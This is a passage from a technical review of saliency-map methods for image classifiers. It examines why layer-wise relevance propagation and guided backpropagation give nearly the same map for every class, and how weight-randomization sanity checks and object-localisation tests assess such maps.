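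Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Gu and colleagues tested, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP is meant to measure how much each pixel contributes to a class score. Bach and colleagues call each unit's share of the score its relevance, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

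A lower unit i with activation aᵢ contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ to an upper unit j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The simplest rule divides j's relevance among the lower units in proportion to their contributions. In a network of ReLU and max-pooling layers, the result is the gradient multiplied by the image, pixel by pixel. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives contributions of 100 and −99, its total is 1, so it passes 100 times its own relevance to the first input and −99 times to the second.

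Bach and colleagues therefore proposed treating positive and negative contributions separately, with an adjustable weight for each. Giving the negative ones no weight at all leaves the z-plus rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺)

Here w⁺ equals w if w is positive and 0 otherwise.

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) introduces deep Taylor decomposition, which requires a map's values to add up to the score and never be negative. The second requirement assumes that no pixel counts as evidence against the class. The method uses the z-plus rule wherever a layer's inputs are never negative.

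Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) use the same rule in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* but describe it as a random walk. A walker starts at the selected neuron and steps down one layer at a time, moving from unit j to unit i with probability aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺. The map shows how likely the walker is to reach each position. They call the method excitation backpropagation.

Bach and colleagues had already considered a rule that gives every input a value with the same sign as the score, and they thought it unrealistic for many classification problems. In their handwritten digit example, the lower part of a 2 counted in favour of both "2" and "6", while the arc at the top counted heavily against "6". Without negative values, the maps for "2" and "6" would lose much of the difference between them.

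The small network from earlier shows the same loss. Its hidden activations are 2, 1, 3 and 0. They contribute 2, −1, 3 and 0 to neuron A, whose score is 4. The z-plus rule excludes the −1 and assigns 2/5 of the score to the first hidden unit and 3/5 to the third. The third unit received 2 from the first pixel and 1 from the second, so the rule splits that unit's share 2:1 between them. A's map is therefore (3.2, 0.8), and the same steps give (1, 1) for B. The cosine between the two maps is about 0.86, compared with 0 for the gradient and 0.8 for guided backpropagation.

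### Different neurons, the same map

Gu and colleagues also made LRP maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" on photographs containing both animals, and each map showed both. Zhang and colleagues had already found the same problem with GoogLeNet, where the excitation map for "elephant" still included the zebra.

Gu and colleagues made LRP maps for eight active hidden neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, using a photograph that the network labels a toyshop. The eight maps looked almost identical. They then used a contrastive variant of LRP to find the patch that seemed most specific to each neuron, and replaced that patch with average pixel values. Replacing a patch often lowered the activation of its own neuron more than that of the others. The neurons therefore did depend on different toys, and their LRP maps should have differed.

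Comparing maps only by numerical distance can hide this insensitivity. Deng and colleagues measured a larger L2 distance between the maps for different classes with deep Taylor decomposition than with guided backpropagation or deconvolution. For individual photographs, however, some pairs of maps were almost the same. In other pairs, one map was blank because its class had a negative score, and the blank map made the distance large.

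Arras and colleagues (2022) claimed that deep Taylor decomposition did not have this problem. They used CLEVR-XAI, a collection of artificial scenes with questions about the objects in them. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, repeated the work and found no visible change in the map when they explained a wrong answer instead of the correct one. The question is an input to the network, so it can affect the activations on the forward pass. A map may therefore highlight the right object even if it hardly depends on the selected answer.

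### Why the starting point stops mattering

Once the photograph is fixed, the z-plus shares for a layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries. Each column belongs to one upper unit and lists the shares that it passes down. The map for class k is then its score multiplied by

Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · eₖ

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a product of non-negative matrices tends toward rank 1 as more matrices are multiplied. At rank 1, all the product's columns point the same way, so the map does too, whatever the starting vector. The selected class can change only the strength of the map, or its sign if the score is negative. Sixt and Landgraf point out that rescaling the map for display usually removes the difference in strength.

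In a network where every layer uses the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), selecting one of the two neurons picks out one column.

| Layers | Map for the first neuron | Map for the second neuron | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The two maps differ by (1, −1) in every row, while their sum triples with each layer. The choice of neuron still affects the result, but its relative effect shrinks as layers are added.

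The proof expresses this idea geometrically. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Each column of a product is a sum of the left matrix's columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside that matrix's cone. Each further matrix can narrow the cone but not widen it, and under the theorem's conditions the cone narrows to a single line.

The theorem excludes sequences whose limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. If two upper units share no inputs, for example, nothing makes their maps converge. The end of the proof also excludes columns with a single non-zero entry. The theorem omits this condition, but it is needed in general. If every layer's matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), the first column of the product stays at (1, 0) however many layers there are, while the second turns toward (1, 1), so the cosine between them never exceeds 0.71.

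This omission does not affect LRP, because its columns each add up to 1. If any two columns of a layer's matrix have at least a fraction m of their shares in common, passing through the layer multiplies the difference between two maps by at most 1 − m. Dividing A by 3 gives the columns (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which have 2/3 in common, so the difference shrinks to a third of its previous size at each layer. In terms of the random walk, two walkers that start at different neurons have a good chance of landing on the same unit at each step, and once they do, their later steps have the same probabilities.

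With negative entries, the columns of a long product are no longer guaranteed to line up. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) rotates every vector by 45 degrees and lengthens it, so its columns stay at right angles in every power. But signed matrices can still collapse. For the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the cosines between the columns of the first three powers are −0.8, −0.976 and −0.997, so the two neurons approach the same pattern with opposite signs. Products of independent random signed matrices also collapse eventually, but this takes thousands of layers when the layers are thousands of units wide.

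### How quickly real networks converge

The theorem is about infinitely long products, while VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. A rough calculation suggests that a few wide layers are enough to erase most of the difference between classes. Suppose that two class neurons have independent, normally distributed weights on 4,096 active units, so the cosine between their weight vectors is close to zero. Replacing the negative weights with zero raises the cosine to 1/π, or about 0.32. Passing the results through another layer of 4,096 units with positive random weights raises it to about 0.999, because each lower unit receives a sum of many positive amounts, which averages out the differences between the classes. The calculation leaves out differences in activation, and trained weights are not independent, but the backward pass through VGG-16 begins with three fully connected layers of about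 this width.

Sixt and colleagues simulated longer matrix products with VGG-16's layer sizes, treating every filter as one pixel wide. The product of non-negative random matrices converged to a single direction, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed the convergence only slightly.

They then measured convergence in real networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. At a chosen layer, they replaced the backward signal with a list of random numbers and continued the backward pass. They did this with five random lists for each of 200 images, and computed the cosine between the results for the same image at each lower layer. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence. A cosine near 1 means that the starting signal no longer affects the direction of the result.

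The LRP rule that equals the gradient times the image did not converge. Every method that alters the gradient's rule, including guided backpropagation and deconvolution, reached a cosine of at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative signals affect each other. The z-plus rule was among the fastest to converge. Its median cosine was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, so the chain does not have to be very long.

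The LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" fit this result. The L1 norm of their difference, 0.000371, is a sum over all 224 by 224 pixels, so the average difference per pixel is below one hundred-millionth on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in convolutional layers by computing the cosine separately at each position. A value near 1 shows that the mix of feature maps at that position no longer depends on the starting vector, but the relative strength of different positions could still depend on it.

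Mixed versions of LRP use the gradient-like rule in the fully connected layers and the z-plus rule in the convolutional ones, and their maps do change with the class. But Sixt and Landgraf explain that the z-plus part still produces a fixed map, which the upper layers can only strengthen or weaken region by region. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the class can adjust the map only on an 8 by 8 grid, and the fine detail inside each region stays the same. Sixt and colleagues found that mixing the rules in ResNet-50 did not prevent convergence across the whole image. ResNet-50's final average-pooling layer sends the same gradient to every position, and the next few layers have only 7 by 7 positions, so their 3 by 3 filters quickly mix signals from most of the image.

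### Shared masks or missing signs?

In the small network, the z-plus rule gives the second hidden unit no relevance for A and the first hidden unit none for B. Gu and colleagues, who instead blame the masks and switches, are therefore not quite right that the same units receive relevance for every class. In a large network, most active units probably do receive some relevance for every class, but the amount may still differ between classes. Nearly every pixel also feeds some active unit in the first layer, so the pixels that can receive relevance cover most of the photograph. The outline of an animal in the map must come from differences in how much relevance those pixels receive.

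Gradient-based maps provide a direct test because they use the same masks and switches. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, compared maps for VGG-16's two most probable classes on 50 photographs. Ignoring the signs of the values, the rank correlation between the two maps was 1.00 for the z-plus rule and 0.76 for the gradient times the image. A correlation of 0.76 is still fairly high, but multiplying both gradients by the same photograph makes the maps more alike, and the two most probable classes are often related.

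A tutorial, *Robust Explainability* (2021), gives a less detailed comparison with a similar result. It shows maps from seven methods for several classes on one image. Many of the methods were insensitive to the class, but gradient saliency was not, and neither was SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

Sixt and colleagues also altered DeepLIFT to keep its positive and negative signals from mixing, and it then converged. Together with the gradient results, this is strong evidence that shared masks alone do not make maps insensitive to the class.

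Gibaru and Nyiri attribute the correlation of 1.00 to the class entering the calculation only through the output layer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the gradient times the image, too, the class enters only through the output layer, and the shares below that layer are the same for every class. The two rules differ in whether the lower layers preserve the differences that the output layer creates.

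Allowing some negative values is not enough to preserve differences between classes. Gibaru and Nyiri tested a version of LRP that gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of −1. About 20% of the relevance in its maps was negative, yet the rank correlation between classes was still 1.00. Sixt and colleagues found that this weighting converged, while weights of 5 and −4 converged less strongly in VGG-16 and gave noisier maps. The gradient-like rule does not limit its shares in this way. When contributions nearly cancel, as with 100 and −99, it can greatly enlarge a small difference between two classes, which probably helps the difference reach the pixels. Near-cancellation also makes the map noisy.

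Gu and colleagues' explanation does account for what the map looks like. The theorem implies that the maps for all classes converge to one pattern, but it doesn't specify that pattern. The activations, masks and switches determine it, and they come from the photograph, so a map that hardly depends on the selected neuron can still show a recognizable zebra.

### Guided backpropagation and deconvolution

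The theorem covers neither of these methods, although their signals also converged in the test. The backward ReLU makes their maps non-linear in the selector, so no single product of matrices describes the map for every neuron.

The three matrices above show that the backward ReLU can have either effect. The table gives the cosine between the maps for two neurons after three layers, first for the plain product and then with negative values set to zero after each layer.

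| Rows of the matrix | Plain product | With the backward ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | −0.997 | 0 |

In the second row, the backward ReLU erases the choice of neuron, which the plain product preserves perfectly. For the first neuron, the signal goes from (1, 1) to (0, 2) and stays there. For the second, it is (0, 1) from the first layer on, so the two maps soon point the same way. In the third row, the ReLU removes the negative values that would have made the maps opposites, so they stay at right angles.

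Whether deleting negative signals makes maps insensitive to the selected neuron therefore depends on the weights and, for guided backpropagation, on the ReLU masks.

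## Tests that change the network or its prediction

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers can show whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The network's predictions become worthless, so a picture of how it reached them should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as the model parameter randomization test.

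### Resetting the weights from the top down

Adebayo and colleagues start with a trained network and make a map for one photograph. They reset the last layer to random values and make the map again, then reset the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. In Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this takes 17 steps. They run the same procedure on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In a second version, they reset one layer at a time and leave the others trained.

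After each step, Adebayo and colleagues compare the new map with the original using four measures: rank correlation with the signs of the values, rank correlation without them, SSIM, and correlation of HOG features. HOG stands for histogram of oriented gradients, where "gradient" means a change in brightness across the picture. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and records how strongly edges run in each direction within a cell. To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random numbers, and all four average scores were within 0.002 of zero.

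Gradient saliency passed the test. In Inception v3, the signed rank correlation between its original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation's maps did not change in any network, however many layers they randomized.

Two methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the image. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. For both methods, the signed correlation fell to zero just as quickly, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after several resets, and the unsigned correlation stayed well above zero. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the multiplication, because a photograph multiplied by random numbers still looks like the photograph. The plain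 gradient is not multiplied by the image, so the multiplication cannot explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi saw so little difference between gradient maps.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. The gradient maps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network. The guided backpropagation map of a digit differed too, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

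### A random last layer acts as a different class neuron

The first step of the top-down test, which resets the last layer, is closely related to the house experiment. The score for class k is wₖ · a plus a constant, where a lists the activations of the units below and wₖ lists the neuron's weights. The backward pass begins by sending wₖ down to those units. Resetting the last layer replaces wₖ with random weights and leaves the layers below unchanged. The forward pass still computes the same activations in those layers, so the ReLU masks and pooling switches are identical. This step therefore changes only the neuron and keeps the bottleneck information r fixed.

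In the earlier small network, if a reset happened to give neuron A the weights of neuron B, the maps would change exactly as they did when B was selected.

Resetting weights to random values is in one way a cleaner comparison than swapping one trained class for another, because related classes may legitimately share a map, while random weights have no such connection to the original class.

As the reset moves further down, the reset layers get new masks and switches as well as new weights. The trained layers below keep their weights, masks and switches but receive a different signal from above. Once the reset reaches the lowest layers, the filters that determine which parts of the photograph remain in the map are random too. The test then measures whether the map depends on anything the network has learned. A map can depend on what the network has learned and still ignore the selected neuron,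 so an overall "pass" or "fail" can be misleading about neuron selectivity.

### The bug in the guided backpropagation maps

When Sixt and colleagues repeated the test, their guided backpropagation maps differed from the published ones. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when early layers were reset. The published finding that the maps do not change at any depth is therefore wrong.

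Other tests support the result for the top layers. In Sixt and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, the guided backpropagation map stayed the same when they reset only the last layer. For the methods that failed, SSIM remained close to 1 even after the reset reached convolutional layers. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticize the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, but they also found that guided backpropagation changed much less than the gradient in tests with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks.

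The bug undermines Adebayo and colleagues' comparison of guided backpropagation with edge detectors. An edge detector's output resembles a guided backpropagation map but involves no trained network. If that map had really stayed the same after every layer was reset, it would have been equally independent of the network. One of their most striking examples was an X-ray of a hand, for which a trained network and a completely random one gave nearly indistinguishable maps. Sixt and colleagues do not say whether the bug affected that pair, but such a close match is the kind of result the bug would produce, so the example deserves little weight.

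Later summaries sometimes leave out these details. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits Adebayo and colleagues with showing that both guided backpropagation and deconvolution fail, but they did not test deconvolution. The evidence that deconvolution fails this test comes from Sixt and colleagues.

### Networks with some trained and some random layers

Nie and colleagues had already published pictures showing where guided backpropagation does depend on the weights. They built versions of VGG-16 with trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights above it, and used each version to make a map of the tabby cat photograph.

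With only the first convolutional layer trained, the map retained much of the photograph. With more trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Once the trained layers included the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. The five layers above were still random, including all three fully connected layers, which combine the network's features into class scores.

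They also did the reverse, resetting a single layer in an otherwise trained network. Resetting the first layer blurred the map. Resetting a layer in the third block left the map sharp but with much of the background still visible, and resetting one in the fifth block gave a clean map without the background.

The pictures cover one photograph and one method, and Nie and colleagues judged them by eye. Still, the pictures fit the corrected reset test well. A guided backpropagation map depends on the learned filters in the lower and middle layers, which remove parts of the photograph, and hardly at all on the layers that distinguish classes. The map therefore contains some information about the network but very little about the selected class neuron.

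### The panda and the busby

Another way to change a prediction is to leave the network alone and alter the photograph imperceptibly. Nie and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every colour value by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂J/∂x)

The change to each pixel is too small to see, but the effects on the error add up over the whole image. After these changes, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a panda as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

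Nie and colleagues conclude that gradient saliency highlights the pixels that matter to the decision and that the other two methods merely recover the image. The test supports the second conclusion better than the first because three things changed together: the pixels changed slightly, some units switched on or off, and the backward pass started from the neuron for "busby" instead of the one for "panda". If a map stays the same, none of these changes had much effect on it, but if it changes, any of them could be responsible.

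Two more maps would help separate these causes, but Nie and colleagues report neither. One is the gradient map for "panda" on the altered photograph, which would keep the neuron fixed. The other is a map of the original photograph with added random noise of the same strength, which would probably not change the prediction. The class comparisons lacked the same kind of baseline.

### Does the choice of task decide the result?

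Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good method can fail the reset test. In a picture from the handwritten digit collection, everything except the digit is blank, so even a random network responds mostly to the digit. A trained network should also base its decision on the digit. Correct maps for the two networks would then both highlight the digit and could look alike.

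They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the test uses. They therefore propose averaging the effect of training over several possible tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) · [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. P(t | x) is the probability that an image like x came from task t. Ordinary digit recognition may contribute almost nothing to this sum, but if another task contributes a lot, the method still depends on the network.

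Yona and Greenfeld built several such tasks:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of about half of the digit images and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete. On complete digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Under both gradient saliency and guided backpropagation, each network's map highlighted the object relevant to its task.
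- **Paired photographs.** They placed a photograph from one group of five classes, such as espresso, next to one from another group, such as baboon. The correct label was always the object from the first group. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, and in the printed examples both methods highlighted only the relevant photograph.

They conclude from these results that the test gives no reason to prefer gradient saliency to guided backpropagation. They compared the maps by eye, but the differences they describe are large, and the results are good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on what a network has learned.

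Yona and Greenfeld's results are not evidence that a visualization depends on the selected neuron, because they compared different networks, whose filters and masks also differed. The baboon in the paired photographs was never the right answer, so the network could learn to suppress baboons in its middle layers. A map made from any of its class neurons might then show the espresso rather than the baboon. Nie and colleagues' results with partly trained networks suggest that guided backpropagation can show this kind of filtering very well.

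To test neuron selectivity on the digits with shapes, Yona and Greenfeld would have to train one network to give both answers and select each in turn. Their results are therefore compatible with a guided backpropagation map that stays the same when only the last layer changes.

### Noise makes a map look sensitive

Binder and colleagues raise a different problem, with the methods that pass. They began with a conflict between tests. Guided backpropagation does badly when layers are reset but does better than the gradient in tests that hide parts of the image.

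They prove that, among maps whose patches are not negatively correlated, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the patches are uncorrelated. For patches with variances σ² in the two maps, the minimum is at most

C₂ / (σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)

For values between 0 and 1, the usual constant C₂ is 0.0009, so the bound is about 0.04 if both variances are 0.01. A method that ignored the network and output fresh random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Rank correlation and squared distance have the same problem. Gradient maps from before and after a reset had a squared distance close to 2, on a scale where unrelated maps centred on zero have a squared distance of 2.

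The same network and photograph always give the same gradient map, so a large change after the weights are reset still shows that the map depends on them. But a method may score worse only because its maps are smoother. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to determine whether a reset has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

This objection weakens the case for gradient saliency more than it helps guided backpropagation, because noise can explain why two maps differ but not why they are almost identical.

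### What survives a reset

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are reset. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no weights above them can make that patch affect the output, so a correct map leaves it blank both before and after the reset.

Networks with skip connections provide a clearer case. Binder and colleagues reset one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34 and compared all 1,000 class scores before and after. The scores were still strongly correlated because much of the signal bypassed the reset layer through the skip connections. LRP maps for the correct class also barely changed, as they should when the network behaves much as it did before.

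Their third argument concerns large activations. Suppose that a random neuron receives input from n_L strongly active units and n_S weakly active ones, and that every strong activation is at least K times as large as any weak one. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L / n_S))

For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. Parts of the image that strongly activate the trained layers will therefore usually dominate the output of random layers too, and a map of contributions will still highlight them.

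These arguments justify some similarity, but not a map that stays almost identical when the last layer changes. A patch of the image that the network doesn't respond to should stay blank, but the parts it does respond to can still affect two neurons differently. A reset last layer also has no skip connection around it, so the class scores do change. The argument about large activations fits guided backpropagation poorly. Binder and colleagues link activations to map values for the gradient times the image, Shapley values and a version of LRP, all of which take the size of a contribution into account. Guided backpropagation uses the activations only to decide which units are on, so a unit with an activation of 10 gets no more signal than a unit with an activation of 0.1 and the same weight.

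### Removing weights and keeping only weak activations

Zheng and colleagues tested the argument about activation size on a trained VGG-16. At each layer, they started the backward pass from either the strongest 10% of activations or the weakest 10% of positive activations. They used guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z-plus rule, and measured the cosine similarity between each map and the photograph.

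In the lower layers, strong and weak activations gave clearly different maps. The difference shrank with higher starting layers and vanished in the higher layers, where both maps approached the ordinary one. A map therefore does not need strong activations to keep its usual appearance. Two maps can have the same cosine similarity to a photograph and still differ from each other, so this measurement alone does not prove that the maps were identical.

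This experiment is also a version of the neuron swap. The strongest and weakest tenths of a layer share no neurons, so a method with good neuron selectivity should usually produce different maps for them.

In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed weights from the top layers instead of randomizing them. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter, which is five of the nine weights in a 3 by 3 filter. The maps lost much more content than they did after randomization. Zheng and colleagues explain that random weights still allow the signals to line up with the image, as their theory predicts, whereas removing weights prevents this. They argue that the result counts against Sixt and colleagues' convergence theorem, which they take to imply that no change in the top layers can affect the map.

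The theorem does not imply this, because it describes a limit and excludes some matrices with many zeros. The removal was also extreme, since 0.25% of the 25,088 inputs to VGG-16's first fully connected layer is about 63, or roughly one for each of the 49 positions in the last pooling layer. Some parts of the image may therefore receive hardly any signal. Convergence in convolutional layers happens mostly within each position, so changing which positions receive a signal can still alter the map.

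The experiment shows that some changes higher in the network do affect these maps. But selecting another class replaces one dense list of weights with another, which is much more like randomizing weights than removing them. Guided backpropagation can therefore be sensitive to the removal of weights and still give the same map for different classes.

### Newer versions of the test

Hedström et al. tried to repair the test with two new versions, which they proposed in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT replaces similarity scores with a measure of how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random. Efficient MPRT is less useful for studying neuron selectivity because it resets every layer at once, omitting the step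 in which only the class neuron changes.

The choice of similarity score matters too. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a reset test on a vision transformer for medical images that produces its own explanation map. The maps before and after the reset had a cosine similarity of 0.963, so by that score almost nothing had changed. But their top tenths of patches overlapped by only 0.109, barely more than the 0.10 expected by chance, and their rank correlation was negative. Smooth maps without negative values can easily have a high cosine even when they rank patches differently. For example, (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine of 0.995 although their order is reversed. A high cosine alone would therefore be weak evidence against guided backpropagation, but Rebuffi and colleagues also found a rank correlation close to 1 between its maps for different classes.

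*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of networks that model the Earth's weather, adds controls that the original test lacked. It randomizes the network with five seeds and compares the trained network's map with the random networks' maps, the random networks' maps with one another, and both kinds of map with the input. This design would suit guided backpropagation well because, if trained and random networks produced similar maps, the comparisons with the input could show whether both were copies of the photograph.

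Other recent studies differ in which layers they reset. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps. Because the correlation is absolute, reversing every sign in a map would count as no change.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) resets only the last three layers of VGG-16, which are fully connected, so the convolutional filters, masks and switches stay the same. It treats this test as one diagnostic among several because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. The maps from SplitLRP, a new variant of LRP, barely changed, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. Gradient saliency maps changed considerably, scoring between 0.19 and 0.42 on the study's three similarity measures, even though the convolutional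 layers' record of the photograph was the same.

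## Tests by object location, pixel removal and human viewers

Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class, yet it scores well in several tests of how useful maps are. Researchers have tested whether a map covers the main object, whether its strongest pixels affect the class score, and whether people can tell from it which class was selected. If a photograph contains only one object, a map of the object should highlight much the same pixels as a map of the evidence for its class. Highlighting the foreground is then enough for a good score, whichever neuron starts the backward pass. A photograph with two objects can show whether a map also reflects the selected class, because the highlighted area in a correct map has to move when that class changes.

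### Outlining the main object

Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps to cut out the foreground object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, each with a mask of the correct outline. They selected the highest-scoring class and made a map of magnitudes as Simonyan and colleagues did. They then passed the map to GrabCut, a program that starts from a rough guess of the object's location, models the colours inside and outside it, and looks for the boundary between them.

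The main score is intersection over union, which divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true object by the number in either. The table gives this score for both networks, along with the percentage of pixels that AlexNet's maps assigned correctly to object or background. The last row replaces the map with a fixed blob in the centre of the image, which requires no network.

| Map passed to GrabCut | Overlap, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG-16 | Correct pixels, AlexNet |
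|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 57.07 | 56.33 | 82.82 |
| Guided backpropagation (DeSaliNet) | 55.57 | 56.25 | 82.31 |
| Deconvolution | 48.26 | 48.16 | 75.85 |
| Central blob | 46.27 | 46.27 | 78.97 |

The method published with the benchmark reached an overlap of 57.3, but it used bounding boxes for 60,000 training images. The gradient scored within a quarter of a point of that, using a network trained only on class labels, with 98 segmented images used to choose settings. Deconvolution scored two points higher than the blob on overlap but lower on correct pixels.

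The blob's score is high partly because GrabCut corrects a poor starting guess. If the predicted object is the same size as the true one, an overlap of 57% means about 73% of the predicted pixels are right, compared with 63% for the blob. GrabCut also seems to work better with a diffuse map than a sharp one, since a map that is strong only along the edges can leave holes in the object. The gradient's small lead over guided backpropagation may therefore have little to do with which map is more accurate.

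Only 215 of the benchmark's 445 categories were among the 1,000 classes that the networks had learned. The other 230 had no class neuron, so the selected class was at best similar to the object in the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the networks learn what objects look like in general, and that gradient saliency and guided backpropagation can extract this information.

This fits their view that the selected class matters little, but it isn't a strong test of that view. The neuron for one breed of dog could well produce a correct outline of another breed. They also don't report separate scores for the familiar and unfamiliar categories. Repeating the test with a random class would have been more informative, because an unchanged overlap would show that the selection made no difference to the outline.

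Even that result would be consistent with gradients that differ between classes only in fine detail, because GrabCut needs only a rough location and its input maps omitted the gradients' signs.

### Removing the strongest patch

Another way to test a map is to remove the pixels it marks as most important and run the network again. Gu and colleagues did this with the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They made a map for each photograph's correct class, replaced a 9 by 9 patch around the map's highest point with average pixel values, and recorded how much the correct class's score fell. The patch covers less than 0.2% of a 224 by 224 image.

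| Patch chosen by | Average drop, AlexNet | Average drop, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, two versions | 0.209 and 0.203 | 0.384 and 0.391 |

On VGG-16, guided backpropagation caused the largest drop. It outperformed both versions of contrastive LRP, which were designed to remove what a class shares with others. Ordinary LRP did about as well as the gradient, although Gu and colleagues had found LRP's maps almost identical for different classes.

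Zheng and colleagues have a plausible explanation for such results. In their theory, a high value in one of these maps marks a place where many active units respond. Removing the pixels there disturbs much of the network's computation, so the class score is likely to fall. For this to happen, the map must reflect the network's activity on the photograph, but it need not depend on the selected neuron.

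The gradient has a further disadvantage in this test because it measures the effect of a very small change to each pixel, whereas replacing a patch is a large change that can switch units on or off. Gradient maps are also noisy, so their highest point may be a single isolated pixel.

Gu and colleagues present the experiment as a test of whether maps discriminate between classes, but they measured only one class score per photograph. Suppose covering a dog's eye lowers the scores of all dog breeds by 0.45. This would count as a success for the correct breed, even though the eye does not distinguish that breed from the others. A better test would use a photograph with two objects, remove the strongest patch for each class in turn, and record both scores each time. If the map did not depend on the class, the strongest patch would be the same both times.

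Guided backpropagation does less well when the whole map is compared. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) made occlusion maps by covering one patch of a photograph at a time and recording how the network's score changed. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the occlusion map and the guided backpropagation map averaged only 0.168. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the smooth Grad-CAM map, reached 0.261.

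Guided backpropagation can therefore pick out one important point well but rank the rest of the image poorly. Some of the mismatch arises because guided backpropagation draws thin edges while occlusion produces broad patches. The low correlation, like the large drop, thus does not measure class sensitivity.

### Pointing at one of several objects

In the pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced alongside excitation backpropagation, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the selected class. This can be very easy on ImageNet photographs, where Gu and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre of the image gave surprisingly high accuracy.

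They made the game harder by keeping the strongest pixels that together made up a chosen share of the map's total, and counting a hit only if all of them lay inside the object's bounding box. Under this rule, contrastive LRP did much better than ordinary LRP, and it also beat guided backpropagation except at high thresholds on VGG-16. The stricter rule penalizes maps that extend into the background, but a photograph with one object still can't be used to test whether a map would move to another object.

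Rebuffi and colleagues played the game on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, many of which contain objects from more than one category. They made a map for every category present and allowed a margin of 15 pixels. They also reported results for a "difficult" subset, in which the selected category covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The table gives the percentage of hits on VGG-16.

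| Method | All photographs | Difficult subset | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 75.8 | 53.0 | 22.8 |
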